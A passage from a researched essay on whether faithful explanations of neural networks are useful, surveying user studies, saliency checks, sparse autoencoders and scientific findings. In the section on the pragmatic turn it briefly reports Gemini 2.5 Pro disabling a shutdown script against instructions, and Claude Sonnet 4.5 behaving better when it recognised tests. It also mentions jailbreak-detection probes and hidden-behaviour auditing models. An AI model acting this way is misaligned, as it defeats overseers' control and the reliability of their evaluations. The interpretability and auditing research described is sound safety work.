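*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reports the experiment that Elton cites, which involved 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model predicted whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each student studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. The student then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations added and repeated the predictions. In a second test, students saw a case, its output and an explanation, and predicted the output for an edited version of the case.

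Two of the five methods clearly helped, each in one setting. LIME, which fits a simple weighted formula to a model's outputs around a single case, raised accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points, from about 71%. Comparing a case with a typical example raised accuracy on edited cases by 9.5 points, from about 63%. These were the only significant results in 20 overlapping comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. But the margins of error were around 9 points, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate benefits. The students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped.

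LIME imitates a network's outputs without describing its internal workings. The other successful method came with a network that picks the class of the closest typical example, so its explanations were faithful to the network's last step. The results therefore don't support one kind of accuracy over the other.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features. Some saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The model used two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) for some participants and eight for others, but both versions gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments.

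A model's formula is as faithful as an explanation can be, because it is the model. People who saw the formula of a two-feature model were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used an eight-feature model with its formula hidden, even though following the predictions would have improved their estimates.

Seeing the formula also made people worse at catching errors. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see that weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't. In a later experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the formula had distracted people from the apartment.

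The eight-feature formula was just as faithful as the two-feature one, but people who saw it predicted the model's prices less accurately than any other group, including those who saw no formula. Lengthening a faithful explanation to just eight weights made it less useful, and Elton's argument depends on something like this being true of users. However, the participants were members of the public estimating prices. An engineer asking why the model overpriced that apartment would presumably have looked first at the bathroom weight.

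### Professionals at work

Results with professionals are mixed. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies that compared clinicians' performance with and without explanations of an AI's advice. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

Even real gains from explanations can be small. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with an AI's predictions alone and with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and harmless lesions equal weight, averaged 79.9% without explanations and 82.7% with them. Thirty-four of the dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically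 impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well, though the last difference could easily be due to chance.

Outside medicine, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports that heat maps helped domain experts with inspection tasks. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), a model's score alone made fraud analysts faster and cut the share of transactions they escalated by 63%, but adding explanations made them neither faster nor more accurate. The researchers suspect that the model relied on the same signals as the analysts, so the explanations only gave them more to read. If so, even a short and perfectly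 faithful explanation would have contained nothing new to them, which makes this a different failure from the one Elton describes.

Explanations may be able to help people more than they have so far. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which an AI helped people to spot deceptive text and to judge whether text was positive. It estimates that explanations that brought out all the useful information in the text could have improved people's accuracy by roughly 10% and 15% over the AI's prediction alone. The actual improvement was much smaller.

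Explanations can also make people accept wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged a language model's answers to questions outside their expertise. Those who thought they might solve a problem with more time were the most easily misled, especially when a wrong answer included a short account of where it came from. They accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw points for and against the answer than when they saw a summary of the model's reasoning.

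All these experiments compare having an explanation with having none, or one style of explanation with another, so we can't tell from them whether a more faithful explanation would have helped more. Some popular kinds of explanation may not be faithful at all.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of an image that supposedly affected a network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. For a model with two inputs, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so a model with different weights has a different map.

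In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether popular methods depend on the network in this way. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, until no learned weights remained. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise.

Gradient maps and maps from a method called GradCAM changed in both tests, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, they still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. These maps look convincing because they outline objects, but an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces strikingly similar pictures. A doctor might find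 such a map over a scan sensible and easy to read, even though it would look much the same if the network had learned nothing.

Other methods were harder to judge by eye. With integrated gradients, a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. But the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, had lost any relation to the original signs almost at once.

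These tests don't settle whether a map is faithful, and a method that fails one version may pass another. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that Guided Backpropagation passes a later version that uses images containing several objects. The neurosurgeons' heat maps came from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels, so insensitivity to the network probably doesn't explain why the maps helped the neurosurgeons so little.

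### Training a sparse autoencoder

Engineers want to detect or change something inside a model, and they need a different tool from a heat map to do it. For several years, the main hope was the sparse autoencoder.

An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse one takes a language model's activations $h$ at one point, typically a few thousand numbers, and rewrites them as a much longer list $z$ that is mostly zeros:

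$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets small values to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that a feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$. Training adjusts the weights on activations from a large amount of text, in order to minimise

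$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z \rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used one with about 131,000 features, of which about 114 were active at a time. Another language model then reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label for it.

The training objective contains a small version of Elton's conflict. Its first term penalises inaccuracy, its second penalises length, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter description. Even a perfect reconstruction would describe only the activations at one point, not how the model computed them or uses them next.

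### Simpler methods did better

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against the features an autoencoder finds. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested whether autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting prompts from users who want help causing harm. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, some with unfamiliar jailbreaks (text meant to bypass a model's safeguards). They expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to handle the unfamiliar prompts better, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

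Their baseline was a linear probe, the same tool as the linear readouts from the orbit networks, trained on the raw activations for the same prompts. They scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Detectors that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training prompts. Detectors that used about 20 features could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

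This is partly because the autoencoder loses information. When the team gave a linear probe the reconstruction $\hat h$ instead of $h$, the probe's score fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader test on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task they trained five ordinary kinds of probe and picked the best one on validation data, then repeated the process with autoencoder probes among the candidates. An autoencoder probe won on 14 tasks, but average performance on the test data fell slightly. Autoencoder probes also brought no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce, mislabelled or unevenly split between yes and no. On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, such as by being in another language, they often did worse than a plain linear probe.

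Autoencoders with more active features made better probes, so a longer and more accurate description was more useful for probing than a short one. The readable labels did help with one repair. A probe meant to detect the phrase "living room" used eight features, including one labelled as being about materials for scientific experiments. On this task and one other, keeping only the feature whose label best fitted the task raised AUROC on the changed data by 0.024 and 0.052.

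The third test concerned steering, which means altering a model's activations to change what it writes. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried to make two Gemma models write about 500 concepts taken from the labels of autoencoder features. Another model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the user's instructions and for fluency. Their harmonic mean is the overall score, which is therefore zero if any of the three is zero.

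The simplest way to steer a model with activations is called difference in means. It averages the activations over texts that contain a concept, subtracts the average over texts that don't, and adds a multiple of the resulting direction to the model's activations. The same direction can also be used to detect the concept.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt, or asking a model whether it is present | 0.894 | 0.929 |
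| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | not applicable | 0.914 |

The third and fourth rows suggest that the labels partly caused the poor detection. The autoencoder often contained a feature that tracked the concept well, but the label pointed to a different one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels tended to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Better selection didn't improve steering, however, so a feature that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily control it well.

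In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and co-authors say they wanted sparse autoencoders to outperform the baseline. Early results looked promising several times, but the advantage disappeared whenever they worked harder on the baseline.

### Was faithfulness on trial?

These failures would count against faithful explanations only if the autoencoders were faithful, and there is good evidence that they aren't. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders in roughly the way that Adebayo and colleagues had tested heat maps. They built versions in which the features' directions or patterns of activity were constrained to random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 as probes, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders, and did slightly better on a test of editing the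 model's behaviour. In artificial data where the true features were known, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, while explaining about 71% of the variance.

More interpretable features aren't reliably more useful either. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 autoencoders and found only a weak relationship between how interpretable their features were and how well they steered a model (a rank correlation of about 0.30). When the researchers selected features for steering, performance rose by about half over the best existing method, and the correlation with interpretability fell to around zero.

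Better use of autoencoders can improve their steering performance. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to help select and label features, and came close to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, on the AxBench tests. In Wu and colleagues' results, LoRA scored 0.615, far above difference in means but below a simple prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen also found evidence that features don't have to be very sparse to work well for steering.

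Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected more fundamentally to the DeepMind test, arguing that even a perfect autoencoder, with no features missing and all of them understandable, might not beat a linear probe. Nothing guarantees that a detector generalises better when it is limited to a few concepts. On this view, the test is weak evidence about autoencoders in particular. Marks also doubts that exhaustive and highly accurate interpretations would be much more valuable than vague ones, and thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague interpretability should be useful already. If so, making explanations more faithful may stop adding much benefit quite early.

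In the discussion that Marks joined, another reader suggested that the model might have its own concept that is close to, but not the same as, what people mean by "harmful intent". A faithful feature would track the model's concept, which would put it at a disadvantage in detecting what people call harmful but could make it better at predicting which requests the model will refuse. Its relevance would then depend on whether the engineer had asked about harmful requests or about refusals.

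### Finding what nobody was looking for

Defenders of autoencoders mostly recommend them for discovery. All three practical tests began with a concept that people had already chosen, so one could collect examples and train a probe. *Position* (2025) argues that autoencoders are more valuable when the concept is unknown, for instance when an auditor wants to find what is biasing a model.

Smith and colleagues found that one of the autoencoder features that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for them. The researchers corrected this and similar flaws before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well. But Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in datasets without using an autoencoder, by looking at the texts that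 an ordinary probe responded to most strongly.

An auditing game is a stricter test of discovery. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 such models, which cover 14 hidden behaviours, and uses AI agents as investigators. The agents often failed to use relevant evidence that their tools had revealed. The people with the apartment formula also failed to use evidence they had, since the weight that caused the error was on their screen.

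*Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures a tool by how much better an agent's predictions are with it than without it. It also warns that results from hidden behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally, because researchers implant the hidden ones with narrow training. In *AuditBench*, the tools' success often depended on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model.

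### The pragmatic turn

These results changed some researchers' goals. Smith and colleagues made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the field should judge its progress by practical tasks. They no longer aim to reverse-engineer whole networks, and they recommend trying the simplest method first.

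Their main example is Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with that recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoder features didn't beat simple steering at this either. The direction had to be faithful enough that removing it changed the behaviour, but the researchers didn't need a complete account of the model.

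Sometimes a useful explanation doesn't describe the network's internals at all. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a script that would have shut it down mid-task, even when told to allow the shutdown. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This short explanation leaves out nearly everything about how the network works, but any engineer can understand it, and the team tested it by changing the prompt.

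Critics think this approach gives up too much. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a researcher at OpenAI, compares practical methods to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. Engineers who don't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that when interpretability has to compete on practical scores with methods that need fewer resources, the work that survives is the work that scored well, which may not have produced understanding. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should pursue the more ambitious goal, and warn that practical tests can also mislead. For example, a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only models that write down their plan to lie.

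*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* also reports that faithful explanations have become shorter. In 2022, an explanation of one simple language-model behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Researchers can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and check the explanation by switching off everything else. But they do this in small models that they train from scratch to have few connections. One reader replied that people could never fully understand a large existing model, because it has absorbed more of reality's detail than anyone can hold in mind. Elton expects a conflict for a similar reason.

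### Varying faithfulness alone

A direct test of the conflict would give people explanations that differ in faithfulness but have the same form and length. It would also give them equally faithful explanations of different lengths, since Elton argues that more faithful accounts of networks tend to be longer. Few studies do either. For example, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* gave 101 radiologists GPT-4's diagnoses in three formats: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. It did not vary how faithful the reasoning was.

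*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) comes closer. Its participants used explanations designed to be faithful, brief or stable in an invented task about the health of aliens. They rated the faithful explanations highest for accuracy, but also rated them highly for narrowing down what to look at. The researchers suspect that participants treated the second rating as a measure of how useful the explanation was. If so, ratings may not separate the qualities that such an experiment needs to distinguish.

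*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) has the cleanest design. Participants saw graphs of measurements over time, with a heat map over the part that supposedly determined an AI's classification. The heat map's format was always the same, but its overlap with the true region was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's classification of 20 new graphs. This isolates one kind of faithfulness, whether an explanation identifies the right part of the input. However, the more correct heat maps were no harder to read, so the design excludes the added difficulty that Elton expects from more faithful explanations.

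Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' two formulas differed in length but were equally faithful. An experimenter could vary both length and faithfulness by giving radiologists short and long accounts of a network such as Elton's vertebra finder, with a more and a less faithful version of each. The radiologists would have to predict the network's mistakes and also find the vertebra, because an account that helps with the first task may not help with the second.

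## Have experts learned anything new about their field from a network's internals?

By Murdoch and colleagues' standard, an interpretation best shows its relevance by solving a problem in an expert's own field. If Elton is right, deep networks should rarely yield such an interpretation. But researchers have published findings about chess, dark matter and Alzheimer's disease from studying a network's internals. How much such a finding counts against Elton depends on whether the interpretation was faithful to the network, whether anyone checked the finding against the real world, and whether experts could have got it from the data alone.

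### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and is far stronger than any person. It combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in the network, although it had not been trained on human games. Later, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people didn't already have.

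They represented a concept as a direction among the network's activations. To find one, they started from positions in which AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it preferred different moves, because the idea behind the better move was probably something the program had learned late. They then compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with continuations that its search had rejected. Write $z_t^+$ for the network's activations after $t$ moves of the chosen continuation and $z_t^-$ for those after $t$ moves of a rejected one. The concept is the vector $v$ with the smallest entries in total that satisfies

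$$v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t.$$

So $v$ has to measure something that the chosen continuation has more of at every step. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the search needs some minimum gap. Keeping the entries small makes most of them zero, which removes irrelevant information.

Many vectors found in this way apply to only one position or describe something people already know, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter was teachability. For each concept, they looked for an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. Training on the surviving concepts improved the early version much more than training on random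 positions from AlphaZero's games.

The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's and grandmasters' games, and extracted the basic patterns in each set. They kept a concept only if, for any given number of patterns, those from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from human games. This removed another 27.1%. A concept that passes is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but some humans may still know it.

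Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
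| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error calculated from their own counts is at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they report, though it probably isn't just luck. A bigger problem is that no grandmasters studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, although early versions of the program had. The players may just have learned to look for stranger moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge.

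In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. Several moves later, White can sacrifice the queen and come out ahead, but only because the pawn is on h6. A chess blogger objects in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* that people often know the idea behind a move like this but miss the move because they can't calculate far enough. The grandmasters' improvement on new puzzles is some evidence against this explanation, since a few examples are unlikely to make a world champion calculate much better.

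The evidence that the concepts accurately reflect the network's computation is incomplete. In the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), strengthening a concept's vector inside the network changed AlphaZero's moves, but the researchers tested this only for concepts that people had already labelled. They also didn't test whether the grandmasters would have learned as much from instructive positions chosen without looking inside the network. Players had been learning from AlphaZero's published games for years.

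The study still weakens Elton's premise that people need a few general statements. The grandmasters saw only examples, without the vectors or any description of the concepts, and Schut and colleagues say that the concepts are hard to put into words without oversimplifying. Similarly, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that the early layers of another strong chess network matched human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but the deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. If the most valuable parts of a network are often the hardest to describe, examples may be the best way to teach them.

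### A formula for dark matter

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) built a network with separate parts and searched for a formula for each, as in the orbit study by Lemos and colleagues. Cranmer's team then applied the method to a problem whose formula nobody knew.

Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and cosmologists want to predict the density of matter around a halo from the halo's mass and neighbours. One part of the network takes a pair of halos and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages a halo receives from its neighbours, and another part predicts the density from this sum and the halo's own properties.

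Cranmer and colleagues first tried this on simulated particles with known forces, which the messages should represent. When a message could contain 100 numbers, the messages didn't represent the forces, and the $R^2$ between the forces and the main components of the messages never exceeded 0.04. When the messages had only as many numbers as space had dimensions, two or three, the $R^2$ was between 0.947 and 1.

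The constraint works because it restricts how the network can encode the forces. If the particles move in a plane and each message has two numbers, the network must compute a particle's acceleration, which also takes two numbers, from only the sum of its neighbours' messages. The only messages that work for every combination of neighbours are the forces themselves, possibly rotated or stretched. With 100 numbers per message, the network can encode the same information in many other ways, and nothing in training favours one that a physicist would recognise.

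A softer constraint, which allowed 100 numbers but penalised large ones, gave an $R^2$ of at least 0.977 in six of eight tests. It failed completely in the other two, which involved electric charges. Networks with this penalty usually predicted better than unconstrained ones, so making a network readable doesn't have to make it less accurate.

The constraint also makes the search for formulas feasible. If each of two parts has a billion candidate formulas, searching for both together means considering $10^{18}$ combinations, compared with two billion formulas when searching for them separately.

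For the dark matter problem, the researchers used a simulation with 215,854 halos. The penalised network used only one number per message, and the search produced

$$\hat\delta_i = C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3 M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j\neq i} \frac{C_4 + M_j}{C_5 + (C_6\,|\mathbf r_i-\mathbf r_j|)^{C_7}}.$$

Here $\hat\delta_i$ is the predicted excess density at halo $i$, $M$ is mass, $\mathbf r$ is position, and the $C$s are constants fitted to the data. The sum adds up the neighbours' masses, giving more weight to nearer ones. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that is based on existing theory and weights all mass within a fixed distance equally.

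In a harder test, Cranmer and colleagues removed the 20% of halos where matter was more than twice as dense as average, and repeated the whole procedure without them. They got a formula of the same form, and compared its errors with the network's:

| | Error on the halos used for training | Error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula doesn't exactly match the network. It does worse than the network on halos like those in the training data and much better on unlike ones. As in the orbit study, the interpretation was more useful than the network partly because it left out some of what the network does.

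However, Cranmer and colleagues did not check the formula against astronomical observations. The data came from one simulation of the universe at one moment, and the simulation already contained the law of gravity, so the formula describes a consequence of known physics. They left the physical meaning of its less familiar terms for later work.

The network probably helped, since a direct search would have needed to handle about 71 neighbours per halo at once. But the new formula has seven adjustable constants, compared with three in the older one, and a cosmologist who had thought of giving nearby halos more weight might have closed much of the gap by hand.

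### Finding what experts already knew

A network's internals more often confirm what experts already know. Singh and colleagues describe three examples from their own work. In each, they tested the interpretation against something outside it, which they call a reality check.

In the biological example, cells take in material through pits that form in their surface and gain a coat of a protein called clathrin, but some pits collapse before they finish. Biologists film the process with fluorescent clathrin, and a network learned to predict from the changing brightness which pits succeed. The researchers turned the network into a much simpler model based on a *wavelet*, a short wave-shaped template that can be stretched and compared with a signal. They adjusted the wavelet's shape to fit the data and to let a few comparisons account for most of what influenced the network's predictions. The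 final model used a weighted sum of 30 such comparisons.

The wavelet responded to a large build-up of brightness followed by a sharp drop, which is what biologists would expect when a pit forms and its coat then breaks up. The simple model also predicted better than the network, with an $R^2$ about 10% higher, and ran more than 200 times faster. Singh and colleagues also tested wavelets made without the network. An off-the-shelf wavelet had an $R^2$ of 0.197 and one learned from the recordings alone had 0.231, compared with 0.237 for the network and about 0.26 for the wavelet learned with the network's help. Roughly half of the improvement over the off-the-shelf wavelet therefore didn't require a network.

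In the second example, a network estimated the total amount of matter in the universe from simulated maps of mass. Individual pixels mean little to a cosmologist, so the researchers calculated how much patterns of different sizes contributed to the estimate. Patterns the size of galaxy clusters contributed most, and cosmologists already knew that these clusters are sensitive to the amount of matter. The result was new information about the network, and it was reassuring because a network trained on simulations can learn to rely on flaws in the simulations. The researchers also tested the method on artificial data in which they knew which frequency determined the answer. It failed to pick out that frequency in 0.4% of cases, compared with about 4% for three popular alternatives.

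The third example involves a flaw in a widely used collection of skin photographs. About half of the images of harmless lesions contain coloured patches, and none of the images of cancers do. A network trained on the collection relied too heavily on the patches. When the researchers penalised it for giving them any importance, its AUROC on images without patches rose from 0.93 to 0.95. Dermatologists learned nothing about skin from this, and the researchers had to know about the patches before they could apply the penalty.

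Much of the work on protein models is also rediscovery. IBM's *AI starts to explain itself in drug discovery labs* describes an MIT study that used a sparse autoencoder on a protein language model, a network trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins. Some of the features matched known protein families and functions. Such matches show that a method can recover real biology, but to learn something new, a biologist needs features that match nothing known, which existing knowledge can't confirm.

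Researchers can deal with this by deriving a prediction from each feature. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers use a language model to propose a biological label for a feature of a network that predicts protein structures, then use the label to make a prediction that could turn out to be false.

### Blood tests and DNA

The best-known claim of a new medical finding concerns Alzheimer's disease. Blood contains loose fragments of DNA, and the company Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades to analyse them. According to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, Pleiades has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of DNA sequences and the chemical marks on them. It could detect Alzheimer's from blood samples, but might have been using any of a huge number of signals. Goodfire, the interpretability company, says Prima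 Mente needed to narrow these down before it could test specific markers in the laboratory and seek regulatory approval.

Goodfire studied the model's internals and concluded that it relied mostly on the lengths of the DNA fragments. The company then trained a simple classifier on fragment lengths alone, and it reached an AUROC of 0.78 (guessing would give 0.5). Goodfire reports on its page *Life Sciences* that this classifier also worked on an independent group of people. This check matters because a difference in how one clinic stored its samples could otherwise look like a sign of disease.

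Elton's argument would not lead one to expect this result, an explanation that fits in a sentence and that a laboratory can act on. But the simple model's score is evidence about patients more than about Pleiades, since fragment length could predict the disease whether or not Pleiades uses it. A direct test of faithfulness would be to change the fragment lengths in Pleiades's input and see whether its diagnosis changes. Anyone with the sequencing data could have measured fragment lengths without a network, but studying the network suggested that they were worth measuring. Goodfire, which sells this kind of analysis, calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, but also describes it as an early example and the robustness check as a pilot study.

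A 2026 study of how cells package DNA used a network mainly to understand data that biologists already had. Stowers Institute's *Stowers scientists develop a new way to visualize what AI models learn* (2026) explains that older methods gave each DNA base a single score for its influence on a network's prediction. A base that raises the predicted signal by 2 at one position and lowers it by 2 at the next would score zero, so it would seem not to matter. The new method, PISA, scores each base's influence on each output position separately.

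The researchers used PISA to identify a technical bias in the measurements. After removing it, they could see which sequences determine the positions of nucleosomes, the spools around which DNA winds. Unexpectedly, some sequences also marked the boundaries of much larger folded regions, which biologists normally find through expensive experiments. Biologists can use those experiments to check the boundaries, but the institute says only that PISA can point to sequences and mechanisms worth investigating. To confirm that a sequence creates a boundary, biologists would have to alter it in a cell and see whether the boundary moves.

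Scientists can also make discoveries with AI without examining a network's internals. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, about 950 copies of Claude searched a DNA database for 21 hours, and one found an unusual series of repeats next to an enzyme's gene. Early laboratory experiments found that the repeats give rise to short RNAs, though Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that nobody yet knows what the system does. Biologists could test this finding without knowing how Claude reached it, so they didn't need a faithful interpretation of the network.

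### Selected successes and a documented failure

Published cases probably give too favourable a picture. A team that studies a network and learns nothing new about its field has little to publish, and a company has little reason to advertise such a result. Singh and colleagues warn that, with so many possible interpretations, researchers can easily propose methods that solve no real problem. Even the successful studies include failures. Schut and colleagues discarded nearly all their candidate concepts, and Cranmer and colleagues say that their method doesn't always recover the right formula. The toolkit *Genome-Factory* (2025) includes a sparse autoencoder for DNA models, but its developers call this an initial step rather than a fully validated discovery tool.

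However, few people may have looked for new knowledge in a network's internals. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that researchers mostly judge scientific models by how well they predict rather than as sources of new concepts. So we don't know how often a serious attempt succeeds.

Biologists would like to use Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on the activity of genes in individual cells, to learn which genes control which others. So far this has largely failed. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) extracted more than 107,000 features from the two models. The features captured much known biology, including which proteins interact and which genes belong to the same pathway, but very little about which genes control others. Only 5 of 48 transcription factors,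 the proteins that switch genes on and off, passed a test for this, even in a version that drew on several tissues.

In a second paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov switched features off, measured the effects on later layers, and compared the results with experiments in which biologists had silenced individual genes. The direction of the effect matched the experiments 56.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Kendiukhov concludes that the models have learned which genes tend to be active together. This isn't enough to predict what happens when one is silenced. For example, two genes that depend on the same third gene will rise and fall together, but silencing one may not affect the other.

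The features were in terms that biologists use every day, but the knowledge biologists wanted mostly wasn't in the models, so a more faithful account couldn't have supplied it. This differs from the failure that Elton predicts. The result is still useful because it gives biologists a reason not to choose drug targets with one of these models.

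## Must an interpretation lose relevance as it gains accuracy?

Elton's claim that accuracy and relevance conflict joins three obstacles, and an interpretation can run into any one of them without the others.

An interpretation can be easy to follow but long, like the join-the-dots model with 41 stored cases, which is tedious to write out in full. Even a short interpretation can rely on ideas the reader doesn't know. The transformer that multiplies by adding exponents has a short description, but a reader who has never met the trick couldn't follow it. An interpretation can also describe a model accurately and still be wrong about the world. "Asthma lowers the risk of death" was short, accurate about the pneumonia model and in words that any doctor knows, but it was wrong about how dangerous pneumonia is for people with asthma.

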